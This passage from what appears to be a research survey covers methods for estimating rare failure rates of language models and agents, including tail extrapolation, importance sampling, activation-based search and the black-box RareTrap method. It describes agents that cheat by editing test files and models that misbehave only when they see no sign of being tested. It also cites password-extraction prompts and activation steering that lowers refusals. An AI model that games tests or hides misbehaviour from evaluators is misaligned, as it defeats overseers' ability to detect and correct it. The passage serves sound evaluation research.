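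$T$ is the error from fitting a line to a few random scores, and $C$ is the error from any curve in the true tail. $G$ is the gap caused by a rare, high-risk kind of case that appears in use but not in the test. The line is then fitted only to the common cases, so the forecast is too low. For example, an agent that cheats only when it finds an editable test file may behave perfectly in folders without one, so the forecaster would have no near misses to extrapolate from.

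Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the risk that a language model's reply to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They also tested a change of distribution, using prompts from a game where the goal is to trick a model into revealing a password. When they fitted the line only to the mildest family of prompts and forecast the results for the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

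The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 for new passwords. For an agent that must cross a grid while avoiding traps, which appear in about 0.15% of layouts, it reduced the error by a factor of 14. The grid experiment measures lost reward, so it is closer to reward hacking than the other experiments, but its agent has no faulty proxy to exploit.

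Training a model to reduce the forecast error can make it more predictable but less safe. In one run without the usual safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. To discourage this, the main version of the method ignores any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score.

### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

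*Importance sampling* means testing cases that are likely to fail more often than they would normally occur, then giving each one less weight. If an input $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ in the search, the ordinary failure rate is

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{x\text{ causes a failure}\}\right]$$

where the last term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

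Suppose developers put an editable test file in half of 1,000 test episodes, although it normally appears in one episode in 10,000. The agent cheats in 300 of those 500 episodes. Each failure gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$, so the estimated rate in normal use is $300\times0.0002/1{,}000$, or 6 in 100,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be 30%, which is far too high. This correction works only if the developers know both probabilities and the test episodes can produce every kind of failure.

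Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating the probability of rare failures in very small language models. The event that stood in for a failure was the model's top choice for the next token being a particular unlikely one, which happened for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each method 65,536 runs of the model. Two versions of importance sampling used the model's gradients to find inputs that made the token more likely. Both did better than two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations.

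They measured error with a loss that depends on the ratio between the true rate $r$ and the estimate $\hat r$:

$$\frac{r}{\hat r}-\ln\frac{r}{\hat r}-1$$

An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero has no finite loss, and importance sampling gives zero whenever the search finds no failure. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the known true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that developers wouldn't have the true rates in practice. They use a loss that stays finite at zero:

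$$\int_r^{\hat r}\frac{t-r}{(t+\kappa)^\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\kappa$ keeps the loss finite, and $\alpha$ controls how much more heavily it penalises an underestimate than an overestimate. At $\alpha=1.5$ the two penalties are about equal, and at $\alpha=2$ with $\kappa=0$ the formula gives Wu and Hilton's loss.

On the same small models, Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. Their method searches the space of internal activations in stages and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and roughly tied for first on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older activation method did better because it tended to overestimate. For a catastrophic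 failure, developers may reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high. The new method assumes a particular distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to errors in that assumption.

Importance sampling can also estimate how often one fixed prompt leads to a bad answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful answers.

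Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the worst of 25 rewordings. The lower figure is far too small to check with their 10,000 ordinary samples. Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk from another.

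### Estimating rates from prompts and replies alone

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe RareTrap, a multi-stage method that developers can use without seeing inside a model. The researchers applied it to replies of at least 20,000 tokens and to extremely repetitive replies.

1. Generate 1,000 prompts from a fixed random procedure and score each reply, for example by its length.
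2. Keep the 100 prompts with the highest scores, and use the lowest score among them as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, keeping only changes whose replies still meet the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target score.

Each completed stage has a probability of about 10%, so if a share $s$ of the current prompts reaches the target after $k$ stages, the estimate is $0.1^k\times s$. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and the final estimate was about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 model replies, but the same number of ordinary samples would have contained only about one reply that reached the target.

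Eshra and colleagues checked the method against ordinary sampling in four settings, and its average estimate fell within the 95% interval each time. They do not claim accuracy for much rarer events. The estimated rates are for artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and changing that model shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as reference measures for comparing models rather than as estimates of what users would see.

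RareTrap needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Reply length works well, but an agent either edits a test file or doesn't, so there are no intermediate scores. A developer might instead try the gap between visible and hidden test scores, though nobody has shown that small gaps lead to serious hacks.

The methods differ in what developers need and what they have to assume.

| Method | What developers need | Main assumption |
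|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating the highest scores | A failure probability for each test prompt | The tail stays straight and includes the same kinds of prompt |
| Importance sampling over inputs | The model's gradients and the probability of each input | The search reaches the inputs that cause failures |
| Staged search over activations | The model's internal activations | The assumed distribution of activations is accurate |
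| Importance sampling over answers | The model's weights and a judge | The unsafe version produces the original's failures |
| RareTrap | Prompts and replies only | Milder cases lead towards severe ones |

### Finding a failure without knowing its rate

A search that finds one failure proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. As Jones and colleagues note, a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss others by looking in the wrong place. Importance sampling estimates the failure rate from a search by correcting for how much the search favoured each input.

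An evaluator can also know how often a model produces an output without finding a single input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the chance that a random input does so is about 1 in $2^{256}$.

A rate that low would be reassuring for a fixed model, but less so for one that developers are still training, because training can make a rare reward hack common once the model has found it. Finding the hack may then matter more than measuring its current rate.

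### When training changes the rate

If a policy $\pi$ spends a share $\mu_\pi(s)$ of its time in state $s$ and fails there with probability $f_\pi(s)$, its overall failure rate is

$$\sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\,f_\pi(s)$$

Training can change both terms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 from the original model is a hack, and the proxy scores hacks above everything else. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers then returns a hack 9.5% of the time. An upper limit of $3/m$ from testing the original model would be correct for that model but far too low for the system that selects from 1,000 answers.

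The rare-mode formula also needs separate frequencies for the tests and for later use:

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon_{\text{use}})^N\right]$$

When the editable test file appears in one episode in 10,000, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. If training then raises its frequency to one in ten, the file will appear about 100,000 times in a million uses instead of 100. Reweighting the old tests could correct for more frequent visits to a known state, but not for states the tests never reached. It also wouldn't show how the new policy behaves in those states.

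The extreme case is a model that looks for signs of being tested and misbehaves only when it finds none. If every test contains such a sign, $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ is zero and more tests of the same kind will never detect the misbehaviour. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure rate over a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability. Their experiments fall far short of this, since they used short inputs with independent tokens.

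Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. Wu and Hilton explain that, with importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause failures and training on them. Failures that the search can't find add nothing to the estimate, so the estimate could fall to zero while those failures remain.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked for a similar problem in the password game. Their risk score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later. They therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies, a test not used in training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 after the first token, and the trained model leaked it in none.
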